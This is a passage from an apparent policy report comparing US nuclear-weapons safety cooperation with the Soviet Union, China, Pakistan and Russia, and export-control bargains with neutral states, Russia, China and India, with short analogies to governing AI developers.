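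The case supports Ding's point about simplicity, because the two countries' weapons engineers had almost no contact and the countries were close to war during the period. But by the time China and Pakistan were possible recipients, everyone in the field already knew what a permissive action link was, so only the difficult part remained to be shared.

### China, 1990–99

China had asked for American help with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, well before Ding's case begins. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes the request in a first-hand history, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He writes that Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen and the first visitor from the West. Agnew's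 hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home rock samples. They also asked for help with the locks. Agnew passed the request on to the Department of Energy, whose officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

Visits became more frequent in the 1990s, and Ding counts nine over the decade. A Los Alamos group toured Lop Nur and several weapons institutes in June 1990, and Hecker was struck by how much the Chinese let them see, given that three of the five visitors worked on foreign intelligence. The visits were mostly tours and talks, without the joint engineering that a complex transfer needs, and the two sides sometimes misunderstood each other's terms. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both safety and security, but American weapons engineers use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security"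 for preventing theft or misuse.

In a May 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and colleagues judged that China had designed its warheads mainly for reliability and kept them safe through strict handling. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off at any single point. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that better withstand fire and impact. The paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with locks.

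That October, Hecker led a delegation to Mianyang, the headquarters of the Chinese weapons programme. The hosts proposed eight fields for joint work, including lasers, shock waves and computational physics. Warhead safety was not on their written list, though they expressed particular interest in it during the visit. While the Americans were there, China carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur. Hecker knew nothing about it at the time, even though the relationship was unusually open by Chinese standards.

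Hecker wanted the two countries' laboratories to begin with basic science and move on to warhead safety as trust grew, which is very close to Ding's theory. But the State Department confined the programme to nonproliferation and the control of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker recalls that most of these officials worried about Chinese spying and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The programme then expanded to include civilian institutes, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had formed with Chinese weapons scientists. The programme's main achievement was a week-long demonstration in Beijing, in June 1998, of ways to guard and account for nuclear material.

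This account complicates Ding's explanation. The Chinese and American engineers did lack the working relationship that complex help requires, which may explain why nobody could transfer a lock in 1998. But they lacked it largely for political reasons, including American officials' decision not to let them build it. Hecker is an interested witness, since he ran one of the laboratories and still believes the cooperation was right, so his frustration with Washington is unsurprising. The narrowing of the programme, however, was a specific decision rather than a matter of interpretation.

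In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to examine American missile and space technology that had reached China, and later extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. The committee's findings, known as the Cox report, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed in 1999 that China had obtained classified information by spying, but thought it had probably used the information to inform its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also recommended assessing whether the laboratory contacts could benefit safety and nonproliferation. Few in Congress took notice. The Chinese government, offended by the accusations, cut off contact with the American laboratories.

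The Cox report shows how vulnerable the programme was, though it can't explain why China received no locks between 1990 and 1998. Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, but suspicion alone was enough to end a programme that dealt mostly with accounting for nuclear material.

### Pakistan, 1998–2003

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that militants might get hold of one. The United States put together a secret aid package for Pakistan worth about $100 million. David Sanger and William Broad revealed it in the *New York Times* in 2007 and reported that it included helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistan's guards could use this equipment without telling the Americans anything about the weapons they were guarding.

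Locks were harder to share, because Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock would contain a hidden off switch that Washington could use to disable their weapons in a crisis. The fear was reasonable, since a modern lock is designed to stop a warhead from working and its buyer can't easily verify everything it does. Engineers from both countries who had worked together for years might have been able to design a lock jointly, or to agree on tests that would satisfy the Pakistani side, but no such group existed. Sanger and Broad reported a second obstacle: the Bush administration had concluded that it could not legally share the locks.

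Pakistan provides Ding's clearest comparison, because the donor, recipient and political climate were the same for the equipment it received, such as goggles, and the locks it did not. Complexity could explain the difference, whereas hostility between the countries or the embarrassment of helping a new nuclear power alone could not. But locks also go inside the weapon, which would raise legal questions and create an opportunity for sabotage even if they were simple to make.

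The United States also learned little about how or where Pakistan used the equipment. Pakistan accepted only the offers of help that did not require openness. Its officials have since said that the country developed its own coded locks.

### Russia, 1994–2007

Complex help went furthest with Russia, whose engineers already had experience working with Americans. In 1988, American and Soviet teams measured the yield of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. In *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, a set of interviews from 2012 to 2015, Evgeny Avrorin, a senior Russian weapons scientist, recalled that during the preparations the Soviet side feared the American measuring cables would also pick up signals that revealed something about the bomb. Explaining the fear would have meant disclosing the secret. The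 teams solved the problem by filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the yield measurement did not need. Avrorin said that this was how they learned to work at the edge of classified subjects.

After the Soviet collapse, Russia was short of money and had thousands of warheads to move and dismantle. In December 1992, Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked the Americans for a private meeting and brought up how to dismantle warheads safely. The US government was slow to respond. Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, proceeded using its own funds, with the State Department's permission to hold seminars. In July 1993, about 30 Russians greeted six Americans at a meeting in Ekaterinburg with a shout of "Colleagues!" By the end of September, the laboratories had 40 small projects under way, worth about $500,000 in total.

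The United States and Russia held four symposia on weapons safety between October 1993 and March 1994, two in each country, without a formal agreement to cover the work, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, an article from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). The symposia let the governments see that their scientists could talk without leaking anything, and when negotiations on an agreement began in February 1994, they took only three short rounds. The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) in December 1994.

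Much of the 1994 agreement between the U.S. and Russian governments limited what the parties could tell each other. They could exchange only unclassified technical information on three subjects: safety during dismantlement, the protection of warheads "through external means", and how to decide which facts about warhead design were fit to publish. A joint committee drawn from the energy and defence ministries approved the programme by consensus, so either side could block a topic. Each side marked its sensitive papers, and the other could not pass them to outsiders without consent.

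The engineers looked for problems they could solve from outside the warhead. A Russian institute built a system to monitor the condition of a warhead in its container during storage and transport. Sandia had a similar system, and each laboratory tested the other's. Neither had to trust equipment it could not inspect, which Pakistan had feared it would have to do. In 2000 American specialists described how they used a common solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to remove explosive that had stuck fast to other warhead parts. One of the Russians announced that the United States had given them a gift. The participants had also agreed early on to write a glossary to prevent the sort of confusion that had hampered the talks with China.

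Lev Ryabev, then a deputy minister in Russia's atomic energy ministry, said that both sides had to benefit or there would be suspicion. Russian institutes welcomed the contracts, especially in the early years. The Americans saw more closely how Russia handled its warheads, and a presidential directive of March 1996 listed greater transparency among the purposes of the cooperation. Neither government had to trade a stated amount of help for a stated amount of access, because working on the same problem provided both.

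The Americans would not share everything. The Russian side believed the US energy secretary had promised high-speed computers, which would have been useful for simulating nuclear explosions as well as for safety. The State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer, which remained a grievance for years.

By 2003, both the funding and the list of permitted topics were shrinking. Ding ends the case in 2007, but the end date depends on what one counts. Arian Pregenzer of Sandia wrote that the agreement expired in 2005. Pregenzer (2011), in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, adds that the warhead-monitoring project ended in December 2008, just short of a full test.

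It isn't clear that the United States gave Russia help as intrusive as what China had asked for. Protecting a warhead by external means is nearly the opposite of building a lock into it, and the Soviet Union had designed its own locks long before. WSSX did go well beyond the accounting and guarding methods that the Americans demonstrated in Beijing, because it dealt with actual warheads, their explosives and their dismantlement. But calling Russia a success and China a failure overstates the difference between the two cases.

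### Other explanations

Ding's account fits the record well, provided that one counts Pakistan twice:

| Recipient | Help in question | Ties between engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | The idea of a coded lock | Very weak | Shared |
| China | Modern locks and other warhead safety | Weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan | Basic guarding equipment | Very weak | Shared |
| Pakistan | Modern locks | Very weak | Withheld |
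| Russia | Methods for safe storage, transport and dismantlement | Strong | Shared |

Other explanations also fit parts of it. American officials repeatedly cited the law, and in Pakistan's case they had a serious argument, because a lock arguably makes a weapon more usable and so falls under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance. The argument is much weaker for China, one of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states. American secrecy law was a stronger barrier, since it protects warhead design from every foreign country that lacks a special agreement. But it also applied to Russia, and the two governments still found a lot of useful work that involved no classified information. The law seems to have limited what the United States could offer, but it left officials considerable choice about whether to look for help they could legally give.

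Political risk is a stronger alternative explanation for the different treatment of Russia and China. Helping China was unpopular after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the Cox report made it almost impossible. Helping Russia was politically risky too. Sandia's director declined an early invitation to visit the Russian laboratories because the political risk seemed too high, and David Nokes, who ran Sandia's side of the work, remembered that many officials still regarded Russia as the enemy. But Russia's collapsing economy and vast, poorly guarded arsenal gave the laboratories' supporters in Washington an urgent case for helping, while China's weapons looked less likely to go missing. Politicians could have treated the two countries differently for those reasons without knowing how well the engineers got on.

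Some officials may have feared that aid would reward proliferation, a risk included in Feaver and Niou's model. That concern could apply to Pakistan, which had just tested nuclear weapons despite international opposition, but it can't explain why the United States refused to help China, whose arsenal was decades old. Even so, the United States spent considerable sums helping Pakistan secure its weapons, though it kept the aid secret, which limited the encouragement to other potential proliferators.

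Risk compensation is the hardest to assess. A state with good locks might keep more of its warheads assembled, or spread them among more units, because it worries less about losing control of one. This was a real concern in the case of Pakistan, which was widely thought to store its warheads and missiles separately. But the fear does not seem to have governed American policy generally, because the Kennedy administration shared the idea of locks with the Soviet Union, the rival with the most weapons to put on alert. The model by Stafford and colleagues weakens this inference a little, because it suggests that safety help is less likely to backfire with a bitter enemy than with a mild one.

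None of these explanations fits all the cases as well as Ding's. The political explanation comes closest, but it is difficult to separate from Ding's because governments decide whether engineers may meet.

### One donor, four recipients

Four cases are enough to reject some simple claims. The United States shared safety ideas with the Soviet Union despite deep hostility, but it did not share locks with China even though both countries had an interest in preventing accidents. The Russian case shows that engineers can work on a rival's warheads for years under rules that protect both sides' designs. The archives and interviews also let Ding trace how officials and engineers reached their decisions, which comparing outcomes alone would not show.

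The same cases don't show how often a working relationship would be enough. In Russia, strong ties coincided with a desperate need for money, an arsenal in disorder, rough technical equality and support from both presidents. Olga Vorontsova, who worked at one of the Russian laboratories, thought the equality mattered because early contacts had reassured the Russians that neither side had a critical advantage. China was well behind the United States, so it had more to learn from an exchange and the Americans had more to lose. With only one example of strong ties, we can't tell which of the other conditions were also necessary.

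The donor is always the United States, which has its own secrecy laws, conflicts between Congress and the president, and weapons laboratories independent enough to start a programme with their own money. A government that controlled its scientists more tightly might never have begun the Russian exchange, but it might also have protected the Chinese one from a congressional committee. The records are also uneven. Much about Pakistan is still secret, and participants in the Russian work were recalling, two decades later, what several of them considered the best years of their careers, which may have made their accounts more favourable.

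Hecker found that Russian and Chinese weapons institutes had worked together since the early 1990s and still do. Open Russian sources describe an extensive exchange on the science behind nuclear weapons, but contain little about safety, security or the control of nuclear material. If the record is representative, close ties between engineers do not produce safety help unless the parties want it. But governments publish very little about such work, and the suspicion in 1994 that Russia had helped China with locks suggests that it may have given some safety help.

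Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular American weapons than about how the laboratories trained people, tested computer codes against experiments and combined university science with secret work. China later rebuilt its own weapons institutes along similar lines, though besides the visits it could draw on published descriptions and on scientists returning from American universities. People pick up this kind of knowledge by working together, as they do safety expertise. The close contact that Ding considers necessary for complex safety help can therefore also spread capabilities, even when everyone obeys the secrecy rules.

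### Attempts to restart work with China

Relations between Washington and Beijing improved after 2001, and both sides tried to revive the laboratory programme. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons programme, told Hecker that he supported the idea. The general in charge, Qian Shaojun, first wanted a letter from the American government declaring that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal", but officials who believed the Cox report rejected "mutually beneficial". He gave up after several attempts in 2005 and 2006.

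The wording mattered to the Chinese scientists because the report had humiliated them at home, where people concluded that their achievements were stolen. The models in the previous section leave out this drawback of cooperation, which affected the people whose consent the Americans needed. Hu also told Hecker that only about 100 of the programme's 20,000 employees worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. Most of the others were more interested in basic science, so the help Washington was most willing to give was of little use to the institution it hoped to reach.

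Civilian work did continue. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese teams improved the protection of 11 facilities that held radioactive material. They then worked together on a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker believes that some of what the civilian institutes learned reached the weapons complex through Chinese colleagues, but the Americans had lost direct contact, so they couldn't be sure how much.

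Hecker had moved to Stanford in 2005 and continued this work there. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe a series of workshops with analysts from the Chinese weapons programme, which ran from 2014 until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. The organisers avoided sensitive hardware. They modelled how terrorists might smuggle nuclear material or use a radiological bomb, and what a security system would have to do to stop them. They assumed that China could by then build any equipment it decided it needed. This resembles the Soviet case more than the Russian one, because the Americans shared ways of thinking about a problem and left the engineering to the other side.

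The contact that remains is unofficial. On 28 and 29 July 2026, Chinese and American experts met at the training centre for a dialogue that has taken place several times since 2018. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, hosted it with two Chinese organisations, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the State Nuclear Security Technology Center. NTI (2026) reported that strategic competition had derailed official engagement on nuclear security. The participants discussed new reactor designs, the use of AI to detect intruders at nuclear sites, and attacks by states on civilian nuclear plants, and they identified areas in which the two governments could cooperate. NTI's account mentions no work on warheads, and the meeting could not bind either government. The dialogue does keep some Chinese and American specialists acquainted, which would save time if their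 governments ever wanted to cooperate further.

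## Case histories of states that accepted export and inspection rules without joining

The United States has made deals on export rules and reactor inspections with several states that agreed to follow a group's rules without joining it. Such deals need much less contact than helping to make a rival's warheads safer, which requires engineers to work close to its secrets. Four of these cases have a record long enough to trace from the outsider's first request to its later conduct. The benefits were licences, satellite launches and nuclear fuel, so the cases are weak evidence about safety help but better evidence about whether an outsider keeps a promise it made in order to trade.

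### The neutral states and CoCom

The United States and its European allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep technology with military uses away from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty, and its members decided by consensus. By 1990 it had 17 members: Australia, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland.

Switzerland, Sweden, Austria and Finland stayed out to protect their neutrality, but they wanted to buy American machines and components and to keep selling to the East. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how Washington used that dependence in 1951, delaying sales of scarce materials until Sweden privately agreed not to pass on American goods and to avoid, where possible, selling its own strategic products to communist countries. Switzerland made a similar bargain orally. Both governments could still say publicly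 that they set their own trade policies.

In 1985 Congress gave such bargains a firmer legal basis by amending the Export Administration Act. Section 5(k) offered a non-member the same licensing treatment as a member if it agreed to export restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's. The benefit was mainly faster licensing. European companies told a visiting American panel in early 1986 that six-month delays were frequent, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*. For countries that qualified, officials had to decide most licence applications within 15 working days, or 30 if they gave notice. Exporters could ship less sensitive goods without applying for a licence, as the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* explains.

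The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists five things CoCom wanted from a cooperating country. The country had to issue documents certifying imports and deliveries, control the re-export of goods from CoCom members, and control exports of its own goods of the kinds on CoCom's lists. It also had to help with checks before licensing and after shipment, and cooperate in catching smugglers. Sweden already had a similar system for sensitive American computers. From 1982, its defence procurement agency inspected a buyer's premises before the sale and every 12 months afterwards.

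American officials granted the benefits in stages as a country put the five elements into practice. By late 1990 the Commerce Department's dates showed large differences between countries:

| Country | First benefit | Most recent benefit | Benefits received, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | July 1989 | 8 |
| Finland | August 1987 | July 1989 | 8 |
| Austria | December 1987 | March 1988 | 4 |
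| Sweden | July 1987 | July 1987 | 3 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | October 1987 | 2 |

Finland was an unlikely country to do so well, since it bordered the Soviet Union and sold it a great deal of electronics. *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) reconstructs the bargain from declassified Finnish files. In May 1985 Rauma-Repola, a Finnish engineering group, signed a contract to build the Soviet Academy of Sciences two submersibles that could dive to six kilometres. The company met CIA officers about a dozen times between 1984 and 1986 and answered even the questions it found commercially intrusive. The officers raised no objection and hinted that the steel hull would not withstand the pressure.

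In February 1986, when the project began to look feasible, the US government changed its mind because it feared that the Soviet navy would use the vessels to cut cables or remove the sensors that tracked its submarines. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of technology restrictions, conceded that the company's information had never reached the right people. The company refused to break its contract, and the American ambassador told Finland's president that the United States had frozen licence applications for goods bound for Finland. Rauma-Repola's openness did not help it, because the officials who listened to it had no authority over those who controlled licences. An AI developer that reports to one agency could have the same trouble with another.

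The two governments settled the dispute in June 1987 by exchanging confidential letters. Finland agreed to stop the re-export of controlled Western goods. For Finnish-made goods, it promised only information and consultation, and it left the screening to the Confederation of Finnish Industries, which would warn the US embassy about sensitive sales. Rauma-Repola could deliver its two submersibles, late and with reduced performance, but could take no more Soviet orders. It gave up a promising line of business so that the rest of Finnish industry could buy American technology easily.

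Jensen-Eriksen writes that only Switzerland had obtained 5(k) status before Finland. According to the official dates, however, Sweden received its three benefits a month before Finland received its first. Sweden then received nothing more for at least three years, and its diplomats complained about this in Washington.

Finnish officials kept their side of the bargain by quietly refusing applications that broke CoCom's rules. A Finnish court convicted two businessmen of treason for selling Western computer equipment to the Soviet Union, but the Supreme Court overturned the convictions in 1991 because Finland had never committed itself to CoCom's regulations. The two men still paid fines under Finnish export law. Secrecy had made it possible for a neutral government to follow CoCom's rules, but it also meant that a court could not apply them as Finnish law.

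By March 1994 the United States listed eight countries as fully cooperating: Austria, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland (Bureau of Export Administration, *Exports to the Republic of Korea (South Korea)*, 1994). South Korea had signed an understanding with Washington in 1987 but received its fullest privileges only on 21 March 1994. CoCom dissolved ten days later, on 31 March (Bureau of Export Administration, 1994). A British diplomatic file, summarised in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 7-16 from FCO 177-1303* (2023), lists Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland among the participants in talks on a successor. In July 1996, 33 countries, including all eight cooperating countries except Hong Kong, approved that successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement (Bureau of Export Administration, *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use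 Items*, 1998). Following CoCom's rules without joining it thus turned out to be a step towards membership of its successor.

The effect of the 5(k) arrangements is less clear. American officials repeatedly told the Finns in the mid-1980s that no substantial leaks were passing through Finland, which suggests that the deal mostly secured good conduct that already existed. Sweden had more to fix, because smugglers had been setting up companies there solely to send computers east. The pressure also had a drawback for the United States. Many European firms told the 1986 panel that they were trying to design American parts out of their products, and each firm that succeeded weakened the threat of withholding those parts.

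### Russia and the Indian rocket engines, 1993

In 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet agency that sold space technology abroad, agreed to supply India's space agency, ISRO, with cryogenic rocket engines and the know-how to build them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen and can lift heavy satellites to high orbits. Russia, which was not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), inherited the contract. In May 1992 the United States announced that every MTCR member considered the sale inconsistent with the regime's guidelines and that American law required sanctions (statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists).

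Russia's space industry needed foreign customers because its own government could no longer pay for it. Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian space agency, told parliament that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from the Indian contract. *Russia's selfish volte face* (India Environment Portal, 1993) reports that Koptev also said cancelling the contract would remove a possible competitor from the launch market. By his figures, Russia met the participation condition because it would gain more from accepting the export rules than from keeping the contract. However, Koptev was defending an unpopular decision and had reason to make the American offer look large.

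Russia and the United States reached agreement late on 15 July 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) reported that Russia would formally join the regime. The chief American negotiator, Lynn Davis, described a smaller commitment in an account preserved by the Federation of American Scientists. She said Russia would follow the guidelines "closely" from 1 November 1993 and halt the transfer to India while it discussed the contract's future with the Indian government. In return, Russia would launch commercial satellites and work with the United States on a space station.

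Russia received part of the benefit two months before it had to start following the guidelines. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between the United States and Russia Regarding International Trade* (1993) shows that the launch agreement took effect on 2 September, the day it was signed. But the agreement set a quota of eight launches to geosynchronous orbit by the end of 2000, apart from one already arranged, so Washington still had something to offer later.

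Nobody inspected Russian factories. American intelligence could probably count rocket engines leaving the country, since they are large and few, but it was much less likely to notice a set of drawings or an engineer giving lessons.

Russia suspended its cryogenic engine contract with India in October 1993, according to ISRO's 1993–94 annual report, cited in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). It eventually supplied seven engines and a ground demonstrator, but not the technology to make them, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation*. Russia became a full member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1995, and its companies won launch contracts and built parts of the International Space Station.

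Russia seems to have kept its promise on the engines. It did worse on its general promise to follow the guidelines. In 1998 and 1999 the United States imposed sanctions on Russian institutes for helping Iran's missile programme, and it held back an increase in the launch quota to press Moscow to stop the institutes. Russia was by then a member of the regime, so membership had not solved the problem either.

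India had no part in the negotiation and lost the know-how it had contracted for. Its engineers did not successfully fly a cryogenic engine of their own until January 2014. The Week objects that no country has fielded a missile with such an engine. These engines are poorly suited to weapons because crews have to load the extremely cold fuel shortly before launch. The guidelines covered them anyway because they treat space rockets and missiles alike. A rule that is easy to apply may therefore block much harmless trade and harm a third party.

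### China's missile pledges, 1991–2004

China wanted American sanctions off its companies and American-made satellites on its rockets. In exchange it made a series of promises about missile exports, each more detailed than the last:

| Date | What China promised or did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to February 1992 | Agreed to abide by the MTCR's original 1987 guidelines | Lifted sanctions imposed in 1991 |
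| October 1994 | Agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent capability" | Lifted sanctions imposed in 1993 |
| November 2000 | Pledged not to export restricted missile components and technology, and to publish a control list | Waived sanctions for past transfers and resumed processing launch applications |
| August 2002 | Published the control list | Left the sanctions of September 2001 in place |
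| July 2004 | Applied to join the MTCR | Would not support admission; members reached no consensus |

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* sets out the wording of the early pledges, which explains much of the later argument. China advertised its M-11 missile as carrying 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, just under the guidelines' 300-kilometre threshold. With the guidelines' 500-kilogram payload, the same missile would exceed that threshold. The principle of inherent capability, which China accepted in 1994, classifies a missile by how far it could fly with that 500-kilogram payload, regardless of the advertised figures.

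That closed one gap, but a dispute continued over components and know-how, which China did not clearly promise to restrict until 2000. A promise by an AI developer not to release models above a certain level of capability would need similar care. Users can make a model more capable by training it further or giving it more computing time, so the promise would have to specify whether the capability measurement accounts for those gains.

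China admitted no inspectors, so the United States relied on intelligence, much of which it kept secret. The American government found in 1991 and again in 1993 that China had violated the guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* points out that the transfers broke China's own pledges and American law, but no treaty. Washington therefore had to judge both whether an export had taken place and whether it counted as a violation, with no neutral body to settle disagreements.

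China's missile export pledge of 21 November 2000 was the clearest exchange. Scoblic (2000) reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* that the Clinton administration immediately dropped sanctions against Beijing for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, while imposing them on the recipients. China promised to publish its list of controlled items "at an early date". According to the Arms Control Association, it had still not done so by August 2002, and the United States was complaining of continued exports. China published the list on 25 August 2002, 21 months after the promise and during preparations for a presidential summit (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

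By then the United States had already withdrawn its side of the exchange. On 1 September 2001, little more than nine months after China's latest pledge, it barred satellite exports to China for two years because a Chinese company had transferred missile technology to Pakistan. When the control list appeared, President Bush did not waive the sanctions, because American officials doubted that China would enforce the list. Their doubts were reasonable, but China got little visible reward for doing what it had promised and may have concluded that there was not much point in doing more.

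American penalties also fell mainly on companies rather than on the government that had made the promises. In September 2003 the State Department imposed another two-year ban on satellite exports because of sales by NORINCO, a Chinese defence firm. At the same time it waived a ban on importing other Chinese government products in fields such as electronics and aircraft, and it kept waiving the ban afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). A country finds it hard to fully enforce a penalty that greatly reduces its own trade, and China's government presumably knew that.

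The launches themselves could spread missile technology. After Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites crashed in 1995 and 1996, American companies helped investigate the failures, and their advice could have made Chinese missiles more reliable. The congressional inquiry that helped end the exchanges between nuclear laboratories began with this concern.

The Missile Technology Control Regime did not admit China, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group did in May 2004, as the Arms Control Association (2004) reported. Zaborsky, in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, argued that China should be admitted because it had improved its export controls and membership would encourage further improvement. The regime's members failed to agree on admission in October 2004 and declined to take up the question in 2005. American and British officials said they still had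 concerns about how China carried out its pledges, according to the Arms Control Association. Because the regime decides by consensus, no single government could have offered China membership as part of a bargain.

Over these years American complaints shifted from complete missiles to components and know-how. China probably restrained its most conspicuous sales, and the control list gave its officials a law to enforce. But Chinese companies kept exporting parts after each promise, and the United States never found a mix of rewards and penalties that stopped them.

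### India's civil reactors, 2005–08

India wanted to buy uranium and reactors abroad, but suppliers had largely cut it off since its 1974 nuclear test. It could not meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's demand for full safeguards without giving up its weapons programme.

In a joint statement by Prime Minister Manmohan Singh and President Bush on 18 July 2005, India agreed to separate its civil nuclear sites from its military ones, declare the civil ones to the IAEA, put them under safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol. It also agreed to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and to follow the export guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, though it belonged to neither. Bush promised that he would ask Congress to change American law and would persuade allies to make an exception for India (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

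The following March, Singh presented the separation plan to Parliament (Parliament of India, 2006). India would put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under safeguards between 2006 and 2014. Only eight of these were new commitments, by the Congressional Research Service's count. The other six used foreign technology and were already under safeguards or due to be.

India also kept control over which sites to open to inspection and when. Its Ministry of External Affairs (2006) called this "solely an Indian determination" and explained that the military programme had grown out of the civil one, which made the two hard to separate. India left eight power reactors outside inspection, along with its fast breeder reactors and the research reactors that made plutonium for weapons.

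This deal has much stronger verification than the Russian and Chinese ones because the IAEA does the checking. India sent the plan to the agency on 25 July 2008, according to the IAEA's *Communication datée du 25 juillet 2008* (2008), the French edition of an official circular. The agency's board approved a safeguards agreement on 1 August, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted its waiver on 6 September. Inspectors can confirm that material at the listed reactors stays in civil use, but they have no right to visit the unlisted ones, so they can't determine how many weapons India is making. Evaluators would face the same limit if an AI developer gave them access to its public products but not to the systems it used internally.

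India did most of what it promised. It placed the last of the 14 reactors under safeguards by the end of 2014, and its Additional Protocol, which is narrower than most, came into force that year. It did not resume nuclear testing. It joined the MTCR in 2016, but China has blocked its entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India bought uranium from several countries, but American companies gained less than they expected, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed reactor suppliers to claims after an accident.

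### The case against the Indian deal

Critics argued that the deal rewarded India for staying outside the NPT and helped it make more bombs. Each charge rests on several premises, and defenders of the deal disputed different ones.

The charge about rewards rests on the treaty's bargain, in which states get civil nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons and accepting full inspection. Defenders replied that the treaty never banned civil trade with India as long as safeguards covered what India bought. Suppliers had made full safeguards a condition of trade only in 1992, and they could change their own rule. This is correct, but it leaves out what other states expected when they joined. Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty in the 1990s, when suppliers were telling every non-nuclear-weapon state that full safeguards were required for trade.

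The next premise is that India would get this trade while keeping its weapons and leaving many facilities uninspected. Defenders accepted this but disputed its importance. They said that three decades of refusing to trade had not made India disarm, and that the realistic alternative was an India with fewer inspected reactors and no commitment on exports. Critics considered the number of inspected reactors a poor measure. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that American law and international practice treated only comprehensive safeguards as enough assurance that nuclear trade would not help a weapons programme. The administration was asking Congress to accept less. The service also reported that American experts thought the type of facility mattered as well as the number, because some types are more useful for making weapons.

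Critics of India's waiver predicted that other states would see less reason to join or stay in the treaty. Defenders considered India a special case, a democracy with a good record of not selling nuclear technology to others. In the decade after the waiver, no state left the treaty, and Pakistan, which wanted a similar deal, did not get one. China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, but it justified them by an older contract. The prediction therefore looks wrong so far, but it was never tested much, because nearly every country had joined the treaty by 2005 and few still had to decide. Many AI developers and their governments have yet to decide whether to join a standards group, so a generous exception for one of them could influence many more decisions.

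The charge about uranium is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year. Its power reactors need 400 tonnes and its weapons programme needs 30, so it is 130 tonnes short. It then puts half its power reactors under safeguards and runs them on 200 tonnes of imported fuel. The remaining power reactors and the weapons programme need 230 tonnes, which leaves 70 tonnes of domestic uranium. If all of that went to weapons, the programme's supply would more than triple, even though inspectors could account for all the imported fuel.

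Defenders granted that imports free up domestic uranium but denied that a uranium shortage limited India's arsenal. In the example, the country could have given its weapons programme 100 tonnes from the start and run its power reactors at half strength. Imports let it build a larger arsenal without giving up electricity, but it could have built that arsenal without them. Defenders added that India had chosen to build weapons slowly, and that its reactors and reprocessing plants for weapons plutonium would limit production even with unlimited uranium. Critics answered that India could also make weapons plutonium in its unsafeguarded power reactors, and that governments usually build more of something when they have to give up less for it.

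The record since 2008 does not settle whether India's waiver helped its weapons program. Public estimates of India's arsenal more than doubled by 2025, as critics would expect, but estimates of Pakistan's grew by at least as large a factor without any waiver. Lawyers also disagree about the NPT's ban on helping other states "in any way" to make nuclear weapons. Critics think it covers indirect help, while defenders think it covers only help meant for weapons.

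The uranium argument also applies to computing power. If a standards group sold a developer chips for a monitored data centre, the developer could move its ordinary work there and use the chips it already owned for work it would rather not show. Even perfect monitoring of the new chips would not detect this. The group would have to ask for some information about the developer's total computing power, or offer help that wouldn't free up the developer's own resources.

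### Specific promises, staged benefits and withdrawal

The deals differed on three features that a standards group could choose for itself:

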